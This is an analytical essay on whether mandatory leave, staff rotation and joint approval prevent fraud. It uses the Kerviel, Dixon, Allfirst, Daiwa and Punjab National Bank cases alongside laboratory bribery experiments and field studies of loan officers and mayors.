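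Kerviel avoided detection by cancelling each false trade before the bank was due to check it, then entering another. For a trade with a start date well in the future, the back office waited until a few days before that date to confirm it with the other party. If the other party was one of the bank's own subsidiaries, the two sets of books were reconciled only once a month. The bank had no control for checking cancelled or modified trades, although one would probably have exposed him.

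### The leave he did not take

This kind of concealment took a lot of work to maintain. The inspectors' two counts total 1,062 false trades over about 30 months, an average of 35 a month, although he did not spread them evenly. A fraud that needs attention this often should be very vulnerable when the trader is away for two weeks.

Kerviel avoided taking leave. The manager two levels above him raised this formally four times, in February 2007, in November 2007 and in Kerviel's annual appraisals for 2006 and 2007. Kerviel repeatedly mentioned his father's death, and the manager accepted the explanation. This was humane, and it shows why a leave rule such as the Federal Reserve's should not depend on one manager's willingness to press a bereaved employee.

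Even compulsory leave might not have exposed Kerviel's false trades if someone else had kept them going, and his assistant was already entering some of them.

### The assistant assigned to one trader

Kerviel's assistant worked in the middle office, which records trades and makes the first checks on a trader's results and positions. He reported to the operations division, which was independent of the traders, so the separation of duties was sound on the organisation chart. But the bank had dedicated him to Kerviel's activity, so he spent all day helping the person whose work he had to check.

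According to the inspectors, he entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades, but the 115 entries they list come to about 11% of the total they counted, so the exact share is uncertain. He also recorded seven provisions of more than €50 million each, at a time when provisions rarely exceeded €1 million. The largest, on 10 January 2008, was for about €1.5 billion.

The inspectors saw signs that Kerviel's assistant had colluded with him. On 31 December 2007 the assistant had sent Kerviel an e-mail with the figure €1,464,129,513 in its subject line, close to the hidden profit of €1,487 million that the inspectors later reconstructed. They argued that nobody could have reached the e-mail's figure without knowing about the fictitious trades. However, they had not heard the assistant's side because a criminal investigation was under way, and they left the question to the courts. The investigating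 magistrates sent only Kerviel to trial, and no court has convicted the assistant of taking part.

The assistant's work is therefore poor evidence of a conspiracy, but it shows how a checker can lose his independence. In July 2007, when middle-office colleagues asked him about a discrepancy, he asked Kerviel for an explanation and passed it on unchanged. Because he worked outside the trading division, Kerviel's own explanation looked like a second opinion. An assistant could have relayed it in good faith because he was used to taking the trader's word.

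A separate reporting line determines who sets an assistant's pay and who can dismiss him, but it has much less effect on whom he talks to or whose explanations he hears first. Sharing the assistant among several traders, or having him obtain evidence directly from the other party to each trade, would have addressed that weakness better than adding another reporting line.

### A manager leaves

Rotation should bring in fresh eyes, but Kerviel's fraud became much larger when he got a new manager.

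Kerviel's first manager had tolerated small unauthorised bets that Kerviel opened and closed within a day. In July 2005 the manager found a bet of around €10 million that Kerviel had kept overnight. He reprimanded Kerviel informally but missed the false trades that hid the bet. The manager resigned in January 2007, and nobody directly supervised the desk from 12 January to 1 April. Its most senior trader formally approved most of the monthly results without any real control over them, and in March Kerviel approved the results of his own main portfolio.

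Kerviel's position in futures on the DAX, the main German share index, was about €850 million on 24 January 2007, two days before the manager actually left. By the end of March, it had passed €5 billion. His bets had already grown roughly fourteenfold between July 2005 and August 2006, so they might have kept growing under the old manager, but the increase in early 2007 was far larger in euros. The timing supports the inspectors' conclusion that the lack of supervision allowed Kerviel to launch the build-up.

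The successor who arrived in April had no specific knowledge of trading. He checked, as he should have, that the desk's net position stayed within its limit, but the fictitious trades made it appear to. He did not regularly examine the record of the day's trades or the tool that explained profits and losses, which would have revealed the fraud. He told the inspectors that he trusted his traders to answer questions. His superior knew he was inexperienced but gave him little help and no written instructions before November 2007.

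A bank that rotates managers on a schedule can fill the post in time, which is harder after a resignation, but a newcomer's inexperience is difficult to avoid in either case. Inexperience can make a checker dependent on the person he checks much faster than friendship does. Kerviel's new manager had no old friendship with him, yet within months was relying on him because he could not easily judge Kerviel's answers himself.

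### Many controllers, one source of answers

The inspectors found 74 alerts about Kerviel's trades between mid-2006 and January 2008. They linked 39 directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, but could not connect the other ten to any fraudulent trade. The alerts came from staff in operations, accounting, risk management and trading support. In May 2007, one controller noticed a trade due to mature on a Saturday. In June, others found unexplained differences of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion between the bank's books and those of a subsidiary.

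Kerviel varied his false trades so that he would seldom deal with the same controllers. When a controller found an anomaly, Kerviel cancelled or changed the trade, which resolved the controller's immediate problem. The inspectors found only three cases in which staff had broken the procedures. The procedures did not tell staff to verify his explanations or to report large anomalies to their managers, and most did neither. Each group dealt with its own discrepancy, and nobody examined the 74 alerts together.

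More frequent rotation of the controllers would probably have made it easier for Kerviel to deceive them, because each newcomer would have been hearing his excuses for the first time. The inspectors' tables suggest that persistent questioners caused him more trouble. Four of the seven forged e-mails went to one middle-office controller who kept returning to the discrepancies in the spring and summer of 2007, apparently because an ordinary excuse was not enough for that controller.

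The problem went beyond scattered knowledge. Another controller raised seven of the ten alerts in 2007 about mismatches between the trading and back-office systems, and six of those concerned fictitious trades. This controller repeatedly saw much the same anomaly in Kerviel's portfolios but did not check his answers or alert a superior. Long experience of a case helps only if the checker also has a duty to act on the patterns they see.

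The controllers were also less independent of one another than you would expect from their number, because most of them took their questions to Kerviel or his assistant. Kerviel was therefore a common cause of their failures.

In November 2007 the bank also received two letters of inquiry from Eurex, the exchange where Kerviel traded many of his futures. One mentioned purchases of 6,000 DAX contracts, worth nearly €1.2 billion, within two hours. The compliance department passed on Kerviel's explanations, and his manager did not pursue the matter.

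The bank did not detect Kerviel's trading from its cash deposits either. From April 2007, his main portfolio accounted on average for a quarter of the net deposits that the bank's equity derivatives division owed its Frankfurt broker, and for up to 60% in early November. The office that posted the deposits received daily figures for each account, but did not know that one of the accounts served only his portfolio. Only one manager, five levels above Kerviel, received a monthly breakdown. At Barings, the London settlements office had similarly seen the total cash leaving the bank but had not matched it to one trader's business.

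### How the bank found out

The bank discovered Kerviel's fraud through a record he could not change. In early January 2008 he attributed eight fictitious trades to an outside firm, and on 7 January this set off an alert about the bank's exposure to that firm. He cancelled the trades two days later, and the support staff told the risk department that the problem was over. One of them later admitted she had not understood his explanation.

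On 8 January, however, the accounting division had received a copy of the records to calculate how much capital the bank needed to hold. That copy still contained the eight trades, and a week later the calculation produced an absurdly high figure. The accountants questioned Kerviel, did not understand his answers and kept asking. He then changed his story, naming a different bank as the other party and supporting the claim with a forged e-mail.

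By the evening of Friday 18 January, more senior staff had taken up the case, and one of them suggested calling that bank the next day. The call showed that the trade did not exist. Reconciliation finally worked because the accountants had their own copy of the data and somebody asked a person outside Kerviel's influence. Neither step required a new controller or a change of post.

### The bank's share of the blame

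A Paris court convicted Kerviel in 2010 and ordered him to repay the full €4.9 billion. France's highest court upheld the conviction in 2014 but ordered a new hearing on damages. In September 2016 the court of appeal in Versailles held him only partly responsible for the loss and cut the damages to €1 million. It found that Société Générale's own failures of organisation and control were a major reason the loss grew so large.

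## Frauds exposed by an absence, and leave or rotation that failed

Kerviel avoided leave, so nobody can know whether a stand-in would have caught him. Other frauds are a more direct test, because some fraudsters went on holiday while the fraud was running, and others stayed for years in jobs that their employers should have divided or given to somebody else.

### Two absences that exposed a fraud

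Rita Crundwell joined the finance department of Dixon, Illinois, a city of about 16,000 people, in 1970 while still at school, and became its comptroller and treasurer in 1983. In December 1990 she opened a bank account in the city's name that only she controlled. Over two decades she stole $53.7 million, which paid for a horse business and a life of luxury, according to prosecutors at the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Illinois (*Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Sentenced To Nearly 20 Years*).

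On 8 September 2009, for example, she moved $350,000 from two city accounts into the city's fund for capital projects, and then into the secret account. The same day she used $225,000 of it to cover a cheque for a horse called Pizzazzy Lady. To justify the payment from the capital projects fund, she forged an invoice from the State of Illinois for sewer work, one of 159 such invoices she forged to show the city's auditors.

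Crundwell's fraud needed little daily attention, and she could make the transfers whenever she was at work. But the bank posted a monthly statement for the secret account, and any colleague who opened it would learn that the account existed, so she collected the city's post herself. According to the Justice Department's indictment, when she went on holiday she had a relative collect it and take out her letters.

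In 2011 Crundwell took 12 weeks of unpaid leave on top of her four weeks of paid holiday. While she was away, the city clerk, Kathe Swanson, prepared the monthly treasurer's report. Swanson had done this several times before without seeing the secret account, according to Shaw Local's *Dixon mayor, clerk endured 6 months of silence* (2012). *Dixon Fraud*, a University of New Mexico teaching case, reports that Crundwell usually told Swanson which accounts to ask the bank about, which is probably why Swanson had missed it. This time Swanson was in a hurry and asked for all of them.

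In his affidavit for the *Criminal Complaint*, Garry (2012), the FBI agent on the case, described the September statement that Swanson received. It showed three deposits totalling $785,000, 84 cheques and 40 other withdrawals. Swanson could not connect the account with any city business, so she took the statement to the mayor, who had never heard of the account either.

Crundwell's arrangement with her relative was still working, but Swanson got round it by going straight to the bank. She was then able to tell the mayor, who was outside Crundwell's influence. He told her to keep quiet and went to the FBI, which arrested Crundwell five months later. According to court documents reported by Shaw Local (2013), the accounting firm CliftonLarsonAllen had known about the account since at least 2010 and had not investigated it.

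New Zealand's Serious Fraud Office describes a smaller case in *$375,000 fraud detected while school employee on leave*. Over seven years, a school's finance administrator paid himself through 77 false invoices charged to a large building project. He created, approved and paid each one himself, using the names of companies that had worked for the school. He very rarely took leave and would not delegate his work.

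During one of the administrator's absences, an outside contractor audited the building project's accounts, saw that the invoices and payments did not match, and told the principal. The absence probably helped because the contractor might otherwise have asked the administrator to explain the mismatch first. Here too, the concealment did not depend on his being there to maintain it. The false invoices had been in the files for years, and nobody would complain if a new one failed to arrive.

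### A trader who worked through his holidays

Unlike Kerviel, John Rusnak took holidays. He traded currencies at Allfirst, a Baltimore bank owned by Allied Irish Banks, and had lost $691 million by the time the bank caught him in February 2002. The fullest account is Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz and Promontory Financial Group's *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks* (2002), often called the Ludwig report. The investigators called their findings preliminary because they had 30 days and Rusnak refused to speak to them.

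Rusnak lost heavily on the Japanese yen in about 1997 and hid the losses with imaginary currency options. A currency option is a contract giving the right to buy or sell a currency at a set price. Rusnak entered his in pairs, so that Allfirst appeared to sell one option and buy another for the same amount and no money had to move. The "sold" option expired the same day and dropped off the books, while the "bought" one stayed on them for weeks as a valuable asset, offsetting his real losses until he had to replace it.

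He also had to keep the bank's daily estimate of his risk below its limit, so he reported late trades that did not exist. A review of 58 days over three months found that he did this on 52 of them. As with Kerviel, two weeks of real absence should have exposed him.

But Allfirst let Rusnak trade from his computer while he was on holiday, which defeated the purpose of the two-week rule. He also traded from home and at night without proper monitoring. The investigators recommended that Allied Irish Banks strictly enforce the two weeks, bar remote access and severely limit telephone calls to the office. Cumulative losses were $90 million at the end of 1999, so two weeks fully away from trading before then could have saved the bank about $600 million.

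### The clerk who stopped checking

Allfirst's policy of confirming every trade with the other party should have exposed Rusnak's false options even while he was at work. At first he forged broker confirmations to satisfy the back office. In September 1998 he mostly stopped forging them, apparently because he had persuaded the employee who confirmed his trades not to check the paired options. He seems to have argued that no cash was changing hands. The supposed counterparties were also in Tokyo and Singapore, so checking meant phoning them in the middle of the night.

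The employee said that a meeting in early 2000 had approved the practice, but the investigators found no one who could confirm this, and the practice had begun before the meeting. They could not tell whether Rusnak had bullied or cajoled the employee, and they had no firm basis for concluding that anyone else in the department knew of the fraud. The employee was close to the definition of a captured approver, because he could still have checked the trades but had accepted an argument that also spared him unpleasant work.

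Rusnak also had goodwill higher up, from Allfirst's treasurer, who lived in the same town, attended the same church and served on the same school board. The treasurer believed Rusnak was a man of good character, which the investigators thought had earned him more latitude. Making Rusnak take two weeks off would hardly have changed the treasurer's opinion. It might have achieved much more to send the back-office employee on leave for two weeks, because a stand-in would have found a pile of trade tickets with no confirmations attached.

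In December 2001 the employee's supervisor noticed two tickets for unconfirmed Asian trades on the employee's desk and, by the supervisor's own account, ordered him to confirm them. On 30 January the supervisor found that the employee was still not confirming the Asian trades, and a search turned up 12 unconfirmed ones. The employee telephoned the Asian banks that night, and those he reached had no record of the options or did not trade them at all. Rusnak then produced 12 forged confirmations and promised to supply a broker's telephone number, but he disappeared before the next working week began.

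Mandatory leave should therefore cover the people who check trades as well as the people who make them. The Federal Reserve's definition of a sensitive position covers both, but a bank concerned mainly with embezzlement could easily overlook a clerk who checks trades and never handles money.

### Rules that existed on paper

India's Punjab National Bank had a rotation rule under which nobody was supposed to hold the same position in a branch for more than three years, a bank executive told Business Standard. But Gokulnath Shetty, a deputy manager, had been at the Brady House branch in Mumbai for more than seven years when he retired in May 2017. ThePrint reported that India's central bank had advised banks in 2011 to adopt staff rotation and mandatory leave immediately.

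Investigators allege that Shetty helped the jeweller Nirav Modi and his uncle obtain unauthorised letters of undertaking, which are guarantees that let a customer borrow from other banks. The bank put the fraud at nearly $2 billion, according to Reuters' *RBI and other agencies missed warning signs* (2018). The International Chamber of Commerce reports that investigators attribute 143 of these letters to Shetty, who denies gaining any money from them.

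The bank might not have been safe even if it had enforced its three-year limit. According to Gulf Times, bank officials told investigators that the practice began in 2008, two years before Shetty arrived. Officials under questioning have a reason to date a fraud before their own time. If they were right, though, the customers had already found a cooperative branch, and moving Shetty might only have introduced them to his successor. The branch's heads did change, and DNA's *Eight former heads at PNB's Brady House under CBI lens* shows how little that helped, although investigators were looking at several of the eight over unrelated loans.

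Joint approval seems to have failed too. The bank sent the letters over SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other instructions, and an official needed a high-level password to authorise them. Shetty told investigators that he had obtained this password without permission and shared it with other employees and directors of Modi's companies, according to the Oman Observer's *Officials illegally accessed Level-5 SWIFT password, shared with firm* (2018). If that is true, Modi's companies could have approved their own requests for guarantees on the bank's behalf.

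The letters did not appear in the bank's account books, so a stand-in who relied on the books would have seen nothing wrong. The bank discovered the fraud in January 2018, eight months after Shetty retired, which suggests that two weeks of leave could have passed without exposing it. The bank responded the next month by transferring 18,000 employees, according to India TV's *Bank Fraud*. India's rule on surprise leave followed in 2021.

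At Daiwa Bank's New York branch, the false assurance concerned separation of duties. Toshihide Iguchi joined as a clerk in 1976 and began trading in 1984, according to the *Daiwa Bank Time-Line*. The Federal Reserve's notice of charges (1995) relied largely on his written confession. Iguchi ran both the trading of US government bonds and the custody department, which held bonds for the bank and its customers. When his trades lost money, he sold bonds from custody to cover the losses and falsified the records. A Daiwa spokesman told reporters "we really trusted him" (Los Angeles Times, 1995).

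Regulators criticised the branch's controls in November 1992 and again a year later. In *Daiwa Bank and the Supervision of Foreign Banks*, Helfer (1995), who chaired the FDIC, told Congress that the branch's managers then told the Federal Reserve in writing that they had separated trading from custody, but the branch carried on as before. The FDIC supervised a sister bank, Daiwa Trust, which had hidden $97 million in trading losses of its own. Examiners had repeatedly criticised Daiwa Trust's managers for not enforcing two weeks' leave. Helfer thought the branch had similar weaknesses, but this is only indirect evidence about Iguchi's own leave.

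Iguchi's fraud ended because he confessed in a letter to Daiwa's president in July 1995. Senior managers then hid the losses from American regulators for almost two months and ordered further transactions to keep them hidden. Leave would not have exposed the losses at that stage, because the managers who would have chosen his stand-in were also hiding them.

### What an absence needs in order to work

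In these cases, leave exposed the two frauds that needed the least attention to keep hidden, which is the opposite of what we would expect if leave works mainly by interrupting concealment.

| Fraud | What needed attention | How often | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon | The secret account's bank statement | Monthly | A stand-in asked the bank for every statement |
| New Zealand school | A new false invoice | Every 33 days on average | A contractor compared invoices with payments during his leave |
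| Allfirst | False late trades | Nearly every working day | A supervisor insisted on confirmations |
| Daiwa | About 30,000 trades over 11 years | More than 50 a week on average | The trader confessed |

The Rusnak case doesn't refute the argument about constant presence, because Allfirst never cut him off from his work. But in Dixon and at the school, somebody new examined a record while the offender was away, even though the concealment had not lapsed. That is encouraging for the problem of capture, where leave has to rely on somebody new reading the record anyway.

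Leave gives someone else a fresh look at the work only if the absent person loses control of it. Rusnak kept control through a computer. Crundwell kept it through a relative with access to the mail, so suspending her login would not have ended her control.

For an absence to expose fraud, someone else must also do the absent person's work when it is due. Swanson requested the statements because the council expected a treasurer's report that month. If Dixon had let the report wait until Crundwell returned, Swanson would have had no reason to contact the bank.

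The stand-in then needs records that the absent person did not write or select. Swanson had earlier worked from Crundwell's list of accounts and found nothing. At Allfirst, staff valued Rusnak's trades with exchange rates that came through his own computer, because the bank would not pay $10,000 for a separate feed. In 2001 a risk analyst found that Rusnak had tampered with the links for the yen and the euro, the two currencies he traded most. An approver's stand-in has the same problem if he judges an invoice by the approver's notes on earlier ones, so he should get the contract from whoever keeps the original.

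Finally, the stand-in should expect to find something. This is the hardest condition to meet, because most absent colleagues are honest and most stand-ins are busy. Swanson was not looking for fraud, and she found it partly because she was in a hurry. A bank can rely less on luck by giving the stand-in a specific task, such as requesting every account and listing each item they cannot explain.

The assignment also has to cover enough transactions. In August 2000, Allfirst's auditors sampled 25 transactions to see whether staff had confirmed them. Only one was a currency option, and it was genuine. About half of the 63 options on the books were false. Checking four more options would have given the auditors a better than 95% chance of finding a false one.

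### The cases that nobody reports

None of these cases can show how often leave works. If 1,000 embezzlers took two weeks off and leave exposed 2% of them, there would be 20 persuasive stories about the value of leave and none about the 980 who returned to work undetected. Crundwell would have been among the 980 in earlier years, because her holidays before 2011 looked just like those of an honest treasurer.

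Larger collections of cases have the same weakness. *Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012) examined 67 frauds by insiders and 13 by outsiders, using US Secret Service files. All but one of the insider cases ended in a conviction, and the researchers warned that it would be hard to generalise from them. Audits were the most common means of detection, at 41%, and customer complaints and colleagues' suspicions were also prominent. A discovery by a stand-in could be counted under colleagues' suspicions, so these categories do not show how much leave contributed.

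On average, insiders had been employed for more than five years before they began the fraud. That fits the idea that long service creates temptation or opportunity, but the study doesn't compare their tenure with that of honest colleagues. Only one case involved collusion with another insider, which is weak evidence that stand-ins are rarely accomplices. A fraudster with an accomplice in the back office is harder to catch, so collusion is probably more common among frauds that never reach a court.

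## Laboratory experiments on rotation and joint approval

Investigators can count only the frauds that somebody has discovered, but economists can record every bribe in a laboratory experiment. They can also run the same game with and without a safeguard to measure its effect. However, the setting is artificial and the sums of money are small.

### The bribery game

Klaus Abbink, Bernd Irlenbusch and Elke Renner designed the standard game at the University of Bonn in the late 1990s. One player acts as a firm and the other as a public official, but the instructions describe only transfers between "player 1" and "player 2", with no mention of bribery.

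In each round the firm may offer the official between 1 and 9 talers, the experiment's currency. Making an offer costs the firm 2 talers even if she refuses. If she accepts, the firm pays the sum and she receives three times as much. There is also a 0.3% chance of discovery, in which case both players are disqualified and lose everything they have earned.

The official then chooses between two options, whether or not she has taken a bribe. The honest option gives her and the firm 36 talers each. The harmful option gives the firm 56 and her 30, and takes 3 talers from each of the 16 other people in the room. Those people lose 48 talers in total, while the official and the firm together gain 14 compared with the honest option.

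Suppose the firm offers 6 talers and the official accepts. If she makes the harmful choice, both end the round with 48 talers, 12 more than they would have earned honestly. If she instead keeps the bribe and makes the honest choice, she gets 54 talers and the firm gets 28. Offering the bribe is therefore worthwhile for the firm only if it thinks she will make the harmful choice at least 40% of the time.

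In a single round, a selfish official would always cheat, so a firm that expected this would never offer a bribe. Over many rounds with the same firm, she has a reason to keep her side of the bargain, because she wants the next bribe. Tirole thought long relationships made this kind of unspoken bargain easier to enforce.

### A new partner every round

In June 1998 the German government ordered regular rotation in federal posts vulnerable to corruption. Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, tested whether this would work, and had some reason to doubt it. Cities had bribed members of the International Olympic Committee to win the Games, for example, even though the two sides had no later decision to bargain over.

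Abbink recruited 54 people, mostly students, who played 30 rounds. A computer matched them with a random, anonymous partner each round. He compared them with 18 fixed pairs from the earlier Bonn experiment. The average offer was 2.93 talers in the fixed pairs and 1.65 under rotation, or 44% less. The share of rounds that ended in the harmful choice was two thirds lower under rotation, at 14.3% compared with 43.3%.

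The fixed pairs had played in an earlier experiment, so Abbink could not assign people to the two groups at random, and some of the gap may come from differences between the groups. However, both groups used the same software, and their instructions differed only in the paragraph about partners. The fall in harmful choices is also too large to dismiss easily. Abbink later published the study in a journal as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*.

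Rotated officials refused bribes about as often as officials in fixed pairs, but they returned the favour less often after an offer. That difference is less certain when offers of similar size are compared. Firms also offered less under rotation, so fewer bargains began and fewer of those were kept.

The rotated firms' offers also depended on how the previous official had behaved. After an official made a harmful choice in its favour, a rotated firm offered 1.2 talers more in the next round than it did after an honest choice, even though it could not tell whether it was facing the same person. In the fixed pairs, the difference was 3.4 talers. In a bank, one lenient approver might similarly encourage the head of buildings to try again with her successor.

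Abbink's officials changed partners every couple of minutes, whereas a bank might move an approver every three years. The players were also anonymous, so a firm could not build a reputation for rewarding leniency. A real head of buildings can keep his reputation when the approver changes, and that kind of reputation sustains the bargain in De Chiara and Schwarz's model. The experiment is therefore good evidence that repeated dealing sustains corrupt favours, but the two-thirds fall is not an estimate of what a three-year term would achieve.

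Abbink's experiment is a poorer guide to an approver who has been sincerely won over. The officials had a table listing the cost of each choice to everyone else, and they knew that any money came from the firm that would gain from the harmful choice. Rotation made them behave better by removing the prospect of another bribe from the same firm, which a sincere approver isn't expecting. The experiment could not test whether a newcomer would see a harm that her predecessor had stopped seeing, because every official knew about the harm from the start.

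Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, repeated the comparison in two countries. In both, officials who had taken a bribe returned the favour less often to strangers than to regular partners. German firms seem to have expected this, since they bribed less often under rotation and offered smaller bribes when they did. Chinese firms showed no significant change, so rotation may not discourage attempted bribery everywhere.

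In *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment with officials who had committed to returning the favour if they took a bribe. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer harmful decisions. A bank that rotates its approvers should probably expect bribery attempts to continue, so it still depends on the new approver to refuse.

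### Two officials with a veto each

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested joint approval with 192 people in Munich and found that it made corruption more common, although in theory it looks safer than rotation because either person can block the deal.

His game closely resembles Abbink's. A briber offers up to 12 units, and the official receives triple the amount if she accepts. She can then deliver a favour worth 16 units to the briber, at a cost of 4 to herself and 24 to the public. The public was represented by other participants in some sessions and by a donation to Doctors without Borders in others, but this made no significant difference to how people played. The same players stayed together for ten rounds.

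In the joint version, two officials first decided separately. If they disagreed, each saw the other's choice and both decided again. If they still disagreed, they had one minute to exchange typed messages. The corrupt deal went ahead only if both finally consented.

| Arrangement | What each official received from an accepted bribe | Deals completed | Average offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One briber, one official | Three times the bribe | 25% | 3.18 units |
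| Two bribers, two officials deciding alone | Three times the bribe | 25% | 3.16 units |
| One briber, two officials deciding jointly | Three times the bribe | 47% | 3.58 units |
| Two bribers, two officials deciding jointly | One and a half times the bribe | 42% | 4.15 units |

The third arrangement isolates the effect of deciding together, because each official has as much to gain as she would alone. If two officials, each with a 25% chance of acting corruptly, had decided independently, both would have acted corruptly about 6% of the time. Together they did so 47% of the time, nearly double the rate for one official. Splitting the bribe, as real officials might have to, reduced corruption only slightly, partly because bribers offered more.

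Much of the difference arose because officials who first wanted to refuse a deal often gave up their veto. In the two joint arrangements, the officials initially disagreed over 144 deals, and 86 of those (about 60%) still went through. If every first refusal had been final, the completion rates would have been about 24% and 22%, close to the rate for a single official. This is a rough calculation, since a blocked deal would have changed how people played the following rounds.

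Schikora also read the messages and identified 132 separate statements. Of these, 56% argued for a strategy to earn more, such as keeping the briber happy or holding out for a larger bribe. Only 12% mentioned the harm to others, and most of those also included an argument about profit. When somebody raised the harm, an argument for profit followed in the same conversation more than three quarters of the time, and 82% of these deals went ahead.

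Two officials deciding together also responded to bribes more consistently than one official did. In Schikora's statistical model, a bribe of 8 units has about a 56% chance of succeeding with one official and a 72% chance with two. For a bribe of 2 units, the chance falls from 15% to 9%. The pairs seem to have worked out that they could earn more by punishing small offers and rewarding large ones. This consistency makes bribery more attractive, because the briber's main worry is that an official will take the money and do nothing.

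It isn't clear how much of this depended on the conversation, because Schikora did not test officials who decided jointly but could never exchange messages. Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, compared groups with and without communication and found no significant effect on the people taking bribes. But this was a student's seminar project, so it is weak evidence that talking makes no difference. Schikora's officials could also influence each other without messages, because they saw each other's first choice.

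Bühren, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, likewise found that groups were more corrupt than individuals, both when paying bribes and when taking them. Their published data cover 504 students at universities in Germany and China. The evidence on bribe payers is less consistent, however. In a separate experiment, requiring two people to agree before offering a bribe had no effect when the players met once but reduced bribes when they met repeatedly.

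These experiments should worry a bank that relies on two signatures, but they test joint approval in unfavourable conditions. The briber pays both officials, so the same temptation can make both of them fail. A bank can choose a second approver who gains nothing from the payment and answers to a different manager. It can also treat a first refusal as final, or refer it to someone outside the pair, instead of asking the approvers to talk until they agree.

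### Why partners lie more

The messages in Munich suggest that people talk each other into corruption, but two people who share a reward may collude without talking. Weisel and Shalvi showed this with a dice game in *The collaborative roots of corruption* (2015). The first player rolled a die in private and reported a number. The second player saw that number, then did the same. If the numbers matched, each player received that amount in euros, so two sixes earned them €6 each. Otherwise, neither earned anything.

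Honest players would report a match in 16.7% of rounds, but the 20 pairs in the main version reported matches in 81.5%. People who rolled and reported both numbers alone also lied, but less, reporting matches in 55% of rounds. The first players' reports were also too high, averaging 5.0 when honest rolls would average 3.5. The first player could not create a match herself, so she could only raise its value by reporting a higher number, which her partner could then lie to match.

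Five of the first players reported a six in all 20 rounds, and all five of their partners reported a match every time. In the other 15 pairs, only five second players reported a match every time. The numbers are small, but the pattern appeared again in Britain. There, five of the seven second players whose partners always reported sixes matched every roll, compared with seven of the other 33. Weisel and Shalvi think people treat a partner's open lying as an invitation to join in.

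When the second player received €1 regardless of her report, matches fell to about 41% of rounds. That was roughly half the rate in the main version but still more than twice what honest players would report, so some people lied only to benefit their partner. A second approver should therefore be stricter if her bonus doesn't depend on what she approves, but she may not be fully independent if she wants to help a colleague.

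Removing the first player's stake instead had nearly the same effect, even though the second player's pay rules did not change. This fits the idea that people lie partly for each other. The effect may also have a simpler cause. A first player with nothing to gain has less reason to report high numbers, and the second player earns less by matching a low number.

A second approver often sees the first approver's signature before deciding, much as the second player saw the first player's number. But the dice players knew when they were lying, and many held back. If the first approver sincerely believes that an inflated invoice is sound, the signature won't suggest dishonesty. The second approver can then sign without having to choose whether to lie, the choice that made some players hesitate.

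## Field data on rotation, leave and long tenure

Loan officers and mayors hold their posts for years, and their careers depend on what they do there, so their records are better evidence about long tenure than laboratory games are. But employers rarely move people at random. If a bank reassigns a failing borrower to another loan officer, a simple comparison will make rotation look like a cause of bad loans.

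### A bank with a three-year rule

Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, found a way round this problem at a large multinational bank in Argentina. The figures here come from the 2008 draft. The final version, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010, has the same main conclusions.

A typical loan officer at the bank looked after about ten small or medium-sized firms. She recommended how much to lend to each one and rated its risk every month, so a bad rating reflected on loans she had recommended herself. The scale ran from 1, the safest, to 5. She could choose freely between 1, 2 and 3, while 4 and 5 were for firms already in default.

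The bank's policy was that an officer should keep a borrower for no more than three years. In the first two and a half years, an officer's chance of losing a given borrower was below 5% a month. It rose above 15% a month just before the third anniversary, and 58% of the pairings that reached month 34 ended within three months. The timing depended on when the officer took on the borrower, which was unrelated to the borrower's health three years later. If the officer's ratings of the borrower changed as the anniversary approached, the prospect of rotation was the likely cause.

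Hertzberg and colleagues also checked whether the firms themselves had changed. They looked at other banks' ratings of the same firms, which Argentina's central bank kept in a register. They also looked at a rating that the officer could not adjust, which the lender's computer produced from accounts and repayment records. Neither showed any pattern around the third anniversary.

The officers' own ratings varied in how well they predicted default. At the end of an officer's first year with a firm, a firm rated 2 was 20 percentage points more likely to default within twelve months than a firm rated 1, after allowing for other banks' ratings. By the end of the second year the difference was zero, so the ratings no longer separated safer firms from riskier ones. By the end of the third year it was 28 points. Officers had become too optimistic about weak firms during the first two years, and they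 downgraded those firms in the third.

Growing familiarity with borrowers does not easily explain this, because it would have improved the officers' ratings steadily. Instead, the ratings got worse for a year, recovered as rotation approached and stopped improving once the rotation date had passed.

### Honest before the successor arrives

Some officers kept their borrowers after three years because the bank neglected to rotate them. The ratings these officers gave had improved in the same way before the three-year mark, so the prospect of a successor was enough to make officers more honest.

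The officers' later careers suggest why. Hertzberg and colleagues had no data on bonuses, so they tracked how many firms the bank gave each officer to manage. An officer who downgraded a firm in her third year with it went on to manage about 15% fewer firms. If she left the downgrade to her successor, the damage to her career was two to five times as large, depending on the estimate. A successor was not penalized for reporting bad news in her first six months, so she had no reason to protect the old rating, and the outgoing officer knew it. Downgrades were about ten times as common in the six months before the expected rotation as in the six months after it.

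The oldest quarter of officers did not change their ratings as rotation approached, perhaps because their reputations were already settled. Ratings changed more among officers who had arranged more lending to the firm and so were accountable for more.

These officers seem to have been hiding their own mistakes rather than colluding with their borrowers. Hertzberg and colleagues argue against collusion because a bank worried about it should have treated a report of bad news as a sign of honesty, and this bank cut the officer's portfolio instead. An approver who has signed the buildings department's invoices for six years has a similar motive, since exposing the department would also expose her. If she expects a successor to pull out the old contracts, she has a good reason to look at them first, unless she sincerely trusts the department.

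The effect also depends on the successor examining her predecessor's work, and on the bank comparing the two reports and holding the predecessor responsible for what she left out. Rotation without these steps would lose most of the benefit. Hertzberg and colleagues suggest choosing the moves at random, because the threat of being moved affects even people who stay, so the bank could make fewer moves. Random dates would also stop officers from waiting until the third year to report honestly. However, they studied one rule at one bank, so their data cannot show whether a two-year or a five-year term would have worked better.

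### Mayors who win another term

In Italian towns, the mayor appoints the official who runs auctions for public works. An engineer sets a maximum price and firms bid by offering a discount on it. In *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement*, Coviello and Gagliarducci (2017) matched 28,058 of these auctions from 2000 to 2005 with each mayor's time in office.

Favouring certain contractors might help a mayor win re-election, or it might lead voters to remove him. Either effect would distort a simple comparison of long-serving and new mayors. Coviello and Gagliarducci therefore compared towns where the sitting mayor had barely won with towns where he had barely lost to a newcomer. Chance decides many close elections, and the two groups of towns were alike in most other respects.

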